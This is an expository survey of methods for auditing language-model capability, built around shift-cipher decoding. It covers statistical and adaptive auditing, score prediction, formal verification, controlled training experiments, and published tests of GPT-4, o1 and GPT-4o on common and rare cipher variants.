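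A similar assumption would make cipher decoding easy to audit. Suppose the auditor knew that, for each value of *k*, a model decodes rot-*k* by moving every letter back by some fixed number of places. If that number were wrong for rot-2, every letter of every rot-2 message would come out wrong. Testing one message per shift, 25 in all, would therefore show whether the model decodes every possible message correctly. But a model that decodes common words correctly and rare words incorrectly violates this assumption, and the 25 messages could easily miss its failures.

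Wu and colleagues recommend that any certificate include its assumptions about the task family. An auditor also needs some reason to believe those assumptions.

### Searching for failures

An auditor who suspects a weakness usually looks for it instead of testing at random. But an auditor who keeps checking a conventional significance test, and stops as soon as it indicates a failure, will eventually get that result even for a good model. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this problem with a technique called testing by betting.

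The auditor sets a required accuracy and starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, the auditor picks a group of inputs and bets that the model's accuracy on that group is below the requirement. Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 70%. A failed test multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a passed test multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

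Ville's inequality limits a gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum in such a game to at most 5%. The auditor can therefore choose inputs freely, stop at any time and report a failure once the money reaches 20 times the starting sum, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly failing a good model. Three failures in a row would be enough (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). In a group where the model is right only half the time, reaching that threshold takes roughly eight tests. The best-performing version in the paper also adjusts its bet sizes to the failures it has seen and allows for a period of searching before the first success. *CELEUS* uses the same kind of process to produce intervals for average performance that stay valid however often an evaluator checks them.

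To pass a model, the auditor must make a second bet, this time against the hypothesis that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within *m* tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at refuting this hypothesis before all *m* tests have been run. After that, the auditor bets that the model's accuracy on the chosen groups is above the requirement, and the model passes if these bets succeed.

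Strictly, a pass shows only that this auditor's search did not settle on a failing group. But by the paper's Theorem 1, if the auditor's strategy always converges on a failing group when one exists, then as the budget grows, passing the audit comes to mean that the model is "globally robust". Many strategies meet this condition in the long run, including random sampling combined with a statistical model of where the errors are.

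However, "globally robust" here covers only groups that make up at least a set share of the inputs, which was 5% in the experiments. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, this reduces to a claim about average error. The worst possible group contains all the failing inputs, plus enough correct ones to reach 5% of all inputs. Its accuracy falls below 90% only if failing inputs exceed a tenth of the group, or 0.5% of all inputs. So the model is globally robust if its overall error rate is at most 0.5%, and 598 random messages without a failure would support that conclusion with 95% confidence. If one message in a thousand were in rot-2, a model that failed on only those messages would still count as globally robust. The hidden block in the theorem would have to be 20,000 times larger to affect the result.

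Automated search is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. In one experiment, the audited system used a language model to extract facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries where errors were likely and tested the weak categories most often. In simulations with science questions, an auditor given the weak spot in advance needed only 15 to 25 tests to expose it.

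In the same simulations, a weak auditor that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance frequently passed models with a real weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming global robustness from such an audit, and they leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work. Until someone can measure it, whoever certifies a model also has to vouch that the auditor's search was strong enough to find its weaknesses.

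### Predicting untested tasks from tested ones

A different assumption is that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all tasks. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, arrange scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. They assume that each score, apart from noise, is a weighted sum of the model's levels of *r* abilities, with weights that depend on the task. Without noise, the table has rank *r*, which should be much smaller than the number of models or tasks.

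An invented example with two abilities, letter arithmetic (*a*) and familiarity with common text (*b*), illustrates this assumption. Suppose a model's score is 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* on rot-13 and 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* on rot-2. A model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 scores 80% on rot-13 and 10% on rot-2, while a model with both abilities at 0.8 scores 80% on each. The rot-13 score is not enough to distinguish the two models, because one equation does not determine two unknowns. Karuturi and colleagues prove more generally that a benchmark with fewer than *r* tasks cannot give an informative certificate for an unseen task.

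With enough suitable tasks, the auditor can solve for the abilities and predict the score on rot-2, with a margin of error. The margin grows if the scores are noisier or if the tasks have nearly the same weights, as rot-13 on news and rot-13 on novels might. When the weights are that similar, small errors in the scores cause large errors in the estimated abilities. Karuturi and colleagues therefore give a procedure for choosing tasks whose weights differ enough to limit these errors. Their table of scores for 157 language models on 86 tasks had an effective rank of 8. Their 95% certificates covered the true score at a rate within 0.8 percentage points of 95%, and were half as wide as those from randomly chosen tasks.

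Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found even simpler structure in published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models in the parts of the table with no missing scores. Their method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only the scores of older models and five scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, but this understates the error because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

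These results are good evidence that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, but weaker evidence for a certificate, for reasons the study documents. A median doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and the typical error varied about 40-fold between models. Predictions became worse when the researchers removed benchmarks or models that closely resembled the target, and when they used only the oldest models to predict the newest. Low rank is thus a property of a particular collection of models and tasks at a particular time. It may not hold for models trained in a new way, which are the models for which an auditor would most want predictions.

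The method also needs the weights for the untested task. Karuturi and colleagues call their certificate an "oracle" one, the statistical term for a result that assumes a quantity is known when in practice it has to be estimated. The natural way to estimate a task's weights is from other models' scores on it. An auditor could then predict a new model's performance on rot-2 without testing it there, if other models have been tested on rot-2. The table has no column for a variant that no model has been tested on, so its weights can't be estimated this way. Each entry in the table is also an average, so a failure on one input in four million would not show up in it.

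### Looking inside the model

The theorem applies only to testers who cannot see inside the model, so in principle a tester with access to the model's parameters is not bound by it. For example, an auditor with the plans of the faulty circuit could read off the two numbers that mark the ends of the block.

Certifying that a transformer is right on every input is extremely hard in general, even with full access to the model, because it requires showing that no input triggers an error. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether any input leads to a given kind of output in transformer encoders that classify text. For one class of encoders that theorists commonly consider, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Limiting the input length makes it decidable, but it remains at least as hard as the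 hardest problems in the class NP, for which no fast general method is known. The question is also decidable for encoders that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but for a broad class of them the time required can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

These results are about whole classes of models, so a particular model may still be easy to verify. They also allow for methods that sometimes give up without an answer, such as formal verification tools for neural networks. These tools calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce, and split the inputs into smaller ranges if the result is inconclusive. They stop when they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

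In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The largest network in this annual competition had 138 million parameters, and leading language models are orders of magnitude larger. The designers of the transformer benchmark deliberately kept its networks small, using two image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

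Most of the properties were local. A typical task was to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for one photograph if every pixel changes very slightly. Even that can take too long. While one benchmark was being prepared, a leading tool failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 such questions within 1,000 seconds each. For some small control networks, with at most about 4,000 parameters, the task was to prove a property for every state within set bounds, which testing cannot do. An auditor would also have to trust the tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, and the organizers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

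Another approach is to work out how a network performs its task and turn the explanation into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 separately trained small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of each network's calculation that fits no explanation. A proof has to allow for the largest errors this part could cause, and those errors compound from one step of the calculation to the next.

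When a proof isn't possible, access to a model's internals may still improve an estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to estimate the probability that it outputs a particular word or word fragment. The target probabilities are between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too low for ordinary sampling to be practical. The estimates apply only to a specified distribution of inputs.

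All these methods also require a precise definition of a wrong answer. That definition takes one line for a cipher, but nobody has a formula that identifies every precedent missing from the legal memos in Reynolds's example.

### Checking each answer instead

An auditor may not need to certify a model whose answers are easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how this works in mathematics and software, where language models now propose formal proofs. A proof checker, which is a small, well-understood program, rejects any proof that contains an error, so nobody has to trust the model.

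The same arrangement works for ciphers. A short program can encode the model's answer with the stated shift, compare the result with the encoded message the model was given, and withhold the answer if the two differ. If the program is correct, the model and program together never give a wrong decoding for any of the 25 shifts, including untested ones.

Such a system may, however, give no answer. A model that could decode only rot-13 would now return nothing for rot-2, which is safer than nonsense but no more useful. Guarantees of this kind can also block correct answers if the check is imperfect. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a safeguard for keeping a model within its intended subject. A medical model scored 73.4% on a standard test without the safeguard, and its score fell as the researchers tightened the guarantee, because the safeguard rejected more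 correct answers. An auditor could certify that such a system stays within its limits, but would still have to measure how often it gives a usable answer.

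## Experiments that train models on one set of ciphers and test them on another

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so when such a model decodes a rot-2 message, outsiders cannot tell whether it learned the general procedure or was trained on many rot-2 messages. Researchers can settle the question by training a new model only on data they generate themselves. The model's parameters start at random values, so whatever it can do afterwards comes from examples the researchers can list. However, these models are usually small, and many are never trained on English sentences.

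### How DataAlchemy works

Zhao and colleagues built an environment of this kind, called DataAlchemy. It applies two operations to meaningless strings of two to six letters, such as APPL. F1 is rot-13, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. The theoretical bound they give does not hold as stated.

Each problem in the main experiments consists of a string and two operation symbols, such as "APPL, F1, F2". The model has to write the string produced by the first operation and then the final answer. The intermediate string is its chain of thought, the steps a language model writes before its answer.

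| Step | String |
|---|---|
| Start | A P P L |
| After F1 (rot-13) | N C C Y |
| After F2 (one place to the left) | C C Y N |

A short program can check every step. The strictest measure, exact match, counts an output as correct only if both the intermediate string and the answer are right. Zhao and colleagues compared four conditions, which differ in how much the test problems share with the training problems.

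| Condition | Example of training chains | Example of test chain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly new | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Wholly new | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

Changing the length of the strings reduced accuracy as much. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one such model produced a four-letter answer, TYYV, instead of TYYDV. Models trained only on chains of two operations failed on chains of one or three.

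For the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the problems. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the share of altered symbols from 5% to 30%, and insertions did the most harm. (Deleting a letter also shortens the string, so some of this decline may be the length problem again.)

The same pattern appeared in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two released language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, by training them further on DataAlchemy problems. Both models scored 100% in-distribution and 0% in the partly and wholly new conditions. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

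Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is pattern matching that fails "even under moderate distribution shifts". They advise developers to test systematically with unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats rather than rely on a test set that closely resembles the training data. They also warn that a model can produce fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which may mislead users more than a plain error would.

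### Which failures were avoidable

The failure in the wholly new condition was unavoidable. A model trained only on F1 has no examples of F2, and the symbol doesn't indicate that it means "move the letters one place to the left", so the model could only guess. The partly new example in the table has the same problem. These two scores of 0% are therefore weak evidence of how models would do on rot-2, whose name states the shift.

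The new-combination result matters more, because the model had practised both operations. But its training data contained only three chains, and in those, whenever F2 came first, F1 came second. A model could therefore fit all the training data with the rule "after F2, always apply rot-13", which ignores the second symbol. On the chain F2 F2, this rule gives the right intermediate string and the wrong answer. The results match this closely, with the intermediate strings right 100% of the time and the answers right 0.01% of the time.

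Zhao and colleagues traced even the 0.01% to coincidence, in strings such as ANAN that both operations turn into NANA. This happens with 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

This experiment is a runnable version of Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. The rules "apply the operation that each symbol names" and "after F2, always apply rot-13" give the same output on every training example and every held-out example from the same three chains. The experiment shows that a model can score 100% on an in-distribution test and fail almost completely on the nearest variant, so the in-distribution score alone cannot certify performance on new variants. It is much weaker evidence that models cannot combine operations they know, because the training data never required the model to use each symbol separately.

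Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on F1 followed by F2 and tested it on F2 followed by F1. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The model had apparently applied the operations in the order seen in training, which gives the same answer for these two operations. An auditor who marked only the answers would have passed it. The researchers then repeated the test with F2 and a third operation, which reverses the string. The order of these two affects the answer, and the model got no answers right.

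The results for the two released models are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about three million in total, drawn from a handful of chains. Such intensive, narrow training may have displaced more general skills. The problems also used arbitrary symbols, so they did not test the models' existing knowledge of named ciphers.

Goedecke makes three objections to the study in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The first is that the task is computation, not reasoning. A real reasoning model often writes "wait" and tries another approach, but a DataAlchemy chain allows only one path. Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones, and that the researchers never compared the models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

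The larger models in the study failed in similar ways, which weakens the objection about size. The comparison with people matters to the question of whether models "really" reason, but an auditor needs to know whether the system will fail, even if a person might fail too. The first objection is stronger, because a system that can check its work and start again might recover from errors that are final in DataAlchemy. An auditor should therefore be cautious about applying these failure rates to such a system. But many of the tasks that auditors have to certify are themselves computation, and the toy problem is a fair model for those.

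### Small models that did generalize

If narrow training data caused the failure on new combinations, more varied data should prevent it. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already run a very similar experiment with many more chains. Their strings had six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed table, as a cipher does. Each problem had five steps, and each step either applied one of four functions or left the string unchanged, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

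A small transformer trained on between 30 and 100 of these combinations handled all 3,125 almost perfectly. DataAlchemy's models were trained on three of the four possible chains, a far larger share, and failed on the fourth. The share of combinations in the training data therefore cannot determine whether a model handles new ones. More likely, dozens of varied combinations rule out shortcuts that three combinations allow.

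Ramesh and colleagues also found that a model trained on only one function at a time could not combine functions. A model that had to give the answer without writing the intermediate strings failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 possible ones. When a function appeared at a position in the chain where it had never appeared during training, the models succeeded only some of the time.

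Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, measured how much variety in its training ciphers a model needs to solve new ones. Their task is the newspaper cryptogram, in which each letter of an English quotation is replaced by another letter and the solver does not get the key. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Shen and Smith trained versions of an 85-million-parameter model on the same number of examples, varying only the number of different keys, from 10 to 10,000, and tested each version on new random keys.

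The model was nearly perfect on keys it had never seen when it was trained on 1,500 keys, but not when it was trained on 1,000. This failure could not be predicted from a low training error, because the error was low in every version and lowest in the versions with few keys, which did worst on new ones. An auditor who tested the 1,000-key version on new quotations encrypted with the training keys might well have seen nothing wrong either. Knowing the number of training keys would have helped only an auditor who also knew that the threshold lay between 1,000 and 1,500, which the researchers found by testing on unseen keys.

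A model can also generalize in one respect and fail in another. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters to work out a cipher from examples in its input. The input alternates between encoded and plain letters and ends with an encoded letter, which the model has to decode. Every input uses a new random key, so memorizing keys doesn't help, and the model has to find the rule from the examples. Learning from examples in the input, without any change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

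For ciphers that always replace a given letter with the same substitute, the model was slightly better than two standard methods at decoding letters under keys it had never seen. One method looks up letters that have already appeared, and the other also guesses the rest from how common each letter is in English. The training messages were English text with the spaces removed. When the researchers switched to random letters, the model needed more examples but still came close to the standard methods. This is a large shift in the data by DataAlchemy's standard, but the model still performed well because the procedure had not changed.

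The same team then tried the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of the message by the next amount in a list, called the key, and starts the list again when it runs out. A model trained on keys of length 32 reached 100% accuracy after 32 example letters, when it had seen every shift in the key once. The researchers then changed the key length without retraining the model.

- With keys of length 16, it again reached high accuracy, but only after 32 examples, twice as many as the cipher requires.
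- With keys of length 20, its accuracy stayed near chance however many examples it received.

Both results are consistent with a model that always takes the shift from exactly 32 places back. This works for a key of length 16, because the key written twice is also a key of length 32. With a key of length 20, the shift 32 places back is the wrong one. A second model, trained on a mixture of key lengths from 4 to 32, levelled off at about 70% accuracy even with 1,535 examples. A simple search program completely solved the same problems after 32 examples.

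An auditor who tested the first model on thousands of new random keys of length 32 would have found no errors once the model had enough examples. The model could handle a vast number of untested keys, but not a key length that a user might easily choose. A claim that a model "generalizes to new ciphers" is therefore too vague to certify. The certificate has to list each setting that may vary, and the auditor has to vary each one in the test.

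### Longer chains of steps

Many real tasks differ from test items mainly in needing more steps. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned the released model Qwen3-4B to apply five operations, such as reversing a string and removing duplicates, to strings of six Greek letters. They used only about 1,660 training problems, all with three steps. The model then solved 99% of new three-step problems and 79% of nine-step problems. A version trained to answer without writing out the steps solved 5% of the nine-step problems.

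The researchers also repeated DataAlchemy's new-combination test in a richer setting. They left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so it appeared in training only on its own. Depending on the operation, the model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of this model, had scored 0.01% on DataAlchemy's new combinations. One obvious difference between the two experiments, among several, is the variety of the training chains. When the model's written steps no longer included the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

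Liang and colleagues explain the success with a theorem. If a model solves a long problem by applying the same one-step skill repeatedly, its final error is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the individual steps, and the constant does not depend on the number of steps. The theorem assumes that each step is in-distribution, even though the whole chain is new. An auditor might hope to apply this result to certify long chains by testing short ones.

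Accuracy on short problems was a poor guide to accuracy on longer ones. If errors on different steps were independent and equally likely, 99.3% accuracy on three steps would imply about 98% (0.993³) on nine. The model scored 79%, so the skill carried over to longer chains, but the error rate was about ten times the rate extrapolated from the short test. One possible reason is that the model writes down the operations still to come, so a nine-step problem begins with a longer list than any in its training data. Even the first steps would then be out of distribution.

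The choice of training problems can matter more than their resemblance to the test. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and a required output format, not on the steps. In each problem, the model had to find the value of one variable from a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another. The researchers trained the released model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different mixtures of these problems and tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

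| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Equal mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Equal mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test scored lowest, even though the total-variation distance between its training problems and the test problems was 0. The model trained on difficulties 1 to 10 scored 39 percentage points higher, with a distance of 1, the largest possible. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that the discrepancy between training and test data governs how well chain-of-thought reasoning works.

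The pattern was the same for a model that the researchers had pre-trained only on simpler problems of this type, whereas Qwen2.5's pre-training had included a great deal of unknown text. Further training on difficulties up to 17 gave the model 79% accuracy at difficulty 20, compared with 43% after further training on difficulty 20 alone.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a version of this result for a much simplified transformer that has to follow one of two chains of links to the end. On long chains, an untrained model wanders between the two and is almost equally likely to finish on either, so the reward barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. The reward distinguishes them clearly on short chains, and from these the model learns the rule "take the next link", which works for chains of any length.

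Other work shows that reinforcement learning needs something to build on. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, trained small transformers from scratch with almost the same two operations as DataAlchemy. Reinforcement learning improved performance on a new type of problem only if the earlier training had already overlapped with it. Their explanation is a formula. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *Q* before training, the best it can reach is

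*Qa* / (1 − *Q* + *Qa*),

where *a* is a number above 1 that grows as training is allowed to move the model further from its starting point. With *a* = 100, a model that is right 10% of the time rises to 92%, a model that is right 0.01% of the time rises only to 1%, and a model that is never right stays at zero.

The formula treats each question separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all questions, so practice on easy problems can raise *Q* on hard ones, as it seems to have done for Ran-Milo and colleagues. Results on combining skills are mixed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. It did not help when earlier training had included no combined problems, even though the model had each separate skill. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports substantial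 gains across different depths of nested string operations.

Given these experiments, it is useful for an auditor to ask the developer how many different values of each setting the training data contained. The answer cannot replace a test, because a number that seems large can still be too small, as 1,000 keys were for Shen and Smith's model.

### What a cheap repair means for an auditor

Zhao and colleagues could repair DataAlchemy's failures by fine-tuning a model on a mixture that included a few examples of the chain it had failed. The model generally started handling that chain when these examples made up about 0.015% of the mixture, or three in 20,000. This supports the view that the model already had most of what the task required and lacked something small, such as the meaning of a symbol.

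In a related test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to handle letters in unfamiliar orders. Accuracy recovered quickly when the added examples closely resembled the test strings, but hardly at all when they differed by three edits. The researchers describe fine-tuning as a limited fix rather than a general solution.

When a few training examples can fix a model's failure on a cipher variant, passing that variant is weaker evidence for an auditor if the developer could have foreseen the test. If a published audit plan tests rot-2, rot-5 and rot-9, a developer can add a few examples of each to the training data, and the model may then pass all three without being any better at rot-3. Fixing the failures from the last audit has the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

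As with individual messages, the best protection is to choose the shifts at random after the model is final, so that the auditor can draw conclusions about untested shifts from the tested ones. But the sample has to be large. If a model fails on five of the 25 shifts, an auditor who tests five at random has a 29% chance of missing all the bad ones. To get that risk below 5%, the auditor has to test 11 shifts. If only one shift is bad, the auditor has to test 24, so they might as well test all 25.

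This approach also requires a complete list of the variants. Where no such list exists, as with legal questions, the auditor has to decide which differences matter. A model may then fail on a difference the auditor did not think of, as Korrapati and colleagues' model did on keys of length 20.

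## Tests of released models on common and rare ciphers

Unlike researchers who train their own small models, outsiders cannot list the ciphers that a released model was trained on. But public samples of web text give a rough idea of how common each cipher is, so a tester can compare a common cipher with a rare one that needs the same procedure. Several groups have done this with shift ciphers since 2023. Newer models have long overtaken those in the early tests, but the results still show how well a score on one shift predicted the score on another, and how quickly a list of a model's failures went out of date.

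### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers in C4, a large public collection of web text, and found that three shifts were more common than the others: rot-13, which is used on puzzle forums; rot-3, which Julius Caesar used; and rot-1, the natural choice for explaining how shift ciphers work. They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 sentences from a news site in each of the 25 shifts. Every prompt named the shift and showed one example, and the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

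GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the rot-13 messages and none in any other shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about half in rot-13, but less than 3% in each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% in rot-2. Rot-2 lies between two shifts that GPT-4 handled fairly well, so difficulty does not explain the gap. Both models also spelled more than 99% of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test, so reading text in tokens, which are chunks of several letters, does not explain it either.

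At a standard of 50% correct, GPT-4's capability envelope for these sentences contained only rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13. These are the shifts an auditor would be most likely to try, since people choose them as examples for the same reasons that they are common in training text. An auditor who picked three shifts at random would have had a 1 in 2,300 chance of picking these three.

A shift's frequency in web text was only a rough guide to accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the C4 web corpus, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have a different balance than C4 of forum posts, where rot-13 is common, and explanatory articles, where rot-1 and rot-3 are common. An auditor can use frequency counts to decide which variants to test, but not to calculate how well the model will do on them.

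The researchers found the same pattern in other tasks. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%, and these two orders are mentioned about equally often in texts. Reversing a list is therefore not hard in itself, which makes frequency a more convincing explanation for the gap with words.

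### Unlikely messages in a familiar cipher

Even within rot-13, accuracy depended on the message. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced some words with less likely ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones, although the same procedure decodes both.

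Many of the wrong answers were more likely text than the correct ones. For example, GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl" when the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl". With unfamiliar shifts, the output could be unrelated to the message. One rot-10 sentence about a university professor came out as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

An ordinary held-out test would miss this weakness, because people usually build rot-13 tests by encoding sentences from existing text, where strange sentences are rare. McCoy and colleagues warn that such a benchmark could lead people to conclude wrongly that a model has mastered rot-13. A larger test would not help much, because the extra sentences would also be ordinary. Someone who used the model to decode passwords or product codes would run into the problem immediately.

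GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not identify its weak spots. After each of 15 wrong answers to questions about counting, word order and rot-10, the researchers asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare variants and unlikely answers were harder for these models. Their follow-up justified this caution, because asking the models to write out their steps raised decoding accuracy substantially. But rot-13 still stood out, and the models still decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones.

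### Memory or procedure?

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) investigated what a model does when it writes out the steps. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter strings, from familiar words to nonsense, encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. In the prompt, they showed the model how to decode a string one letter at a time.

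GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered without working step by step, and averaged 32% when it did work step by step. When the researchers turned the same task into arithmetic on lists of numbers, it was almost perfect. GPT-4 could therefore do the sums that a shift cipher requires, but did not do them reliably when the task used letters.

To find out what it was doing instead, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what different ways of decoding would look like across the shifts.

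- A model that follows the procedure exactly scores 100% on every shift.
- A model that follows it with occasional slips does worse the further it has to count. Moving one letter forward undoes rot-25, so the distance is the smaller of *k* and 26 − *k*, and rot-13 is the hardest shift. If each one-letter move went wrong 1% of the time, for instance, the model would decode 93% of seven-letter words in rot-1 and 40% in rot-13.
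- A model that relies on remembered examples does best on the shifts that are common in its training text, and rot-13 is the most common.
- A model that leans toward likely text does better on familiar words than on nonsense.

Rot-13 is the most informative shift because accuracy there should be lowest if models make slips while decoding and highest if they rely on memory. All three language models showed signs of both. Their accuracy generally fell as the distance each letter had to move grew, and rose again toward rot-25, as expected from slips, but it also jumped at rot-13. In a regression on GPT-4's results, the distance, the frequency of the shift and the likelihood of the answer each had an independent effect. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the nonsense strings.

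The researchers also checked whether GPT-4's final answers followed from its steps. These are the results for 100 of the most likely words in each of two shifts.

| GPT-4, out of 100 words | Rot-4 | Rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step right | 26 | 16 |
| Final answer right | 53 | 70 |
| Final answer right although a step was wrong | 34 | 55 |

GPT-4 made more mistakes in its steps on rot-13 but gave more correct answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that on rot-13 it could also recall the answer directly from the encoded word, which could make up for errors in its steps. A model can also recover from an error when the correct answer is a likely word. For example, after decoding S, T, A and Z, it may write "stay".

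On rot-13, 55 of the 70 correct answers followed a faulty chain of steps, so they were poor evidence of a procedure that would work on another shift. An auditor who marked only the answers would have seen 70% accuracy and might have expected about the same on other shifts. The written steps still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to print an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without steps.

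### Ceiling effects in a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On five tasks that each had a common and a rare variant, o1 scored about the same on both variants. An auditor might have concluded from these results that rare variants were no longer a problem.

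The researchers suspected a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that scores near 100% leave no room for a difference to show, so they made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with *i*, so that the first letter was no help. In the other, it decoded unlikely sentences in rot-13 and in rot-12, which is over 100 times rarer online. o1 now scored higher on the common variant of both tasks, although it had decoded ordinary sentences equally well in the two ciphers.

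The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference to accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 47% on the least likely sentences and 92% on the most likely.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it used. The model used far more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly identical. The same was true of acronyms, where it scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for both variants. Token counts can therefore help an auditor decide where to look when the scores are all near the top. Higher counts don't prove a weakness, because a model that carefully works through an unfamiliar case, as a user would want, will also use more tokens.

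If two variants both score close to 100%, an auditor can certify their accuracy on the kind of message tested, within the usual margin of error. The auditor cannot conclude from equal scores on easy messages that the variants are equally safe on harder ones.

### Newer models, more shifts

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) proposed shift ciphers as a benchmark because anyone can generate endless new messages, so a model cannot have memorized them all. They tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, without outside tools at the end of December 2024. The table gives its accuracy with a simple prompt that let it write out its reasoning.

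| GPT-4o | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding random letters | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding random letters | 4% | 0% | 4% |

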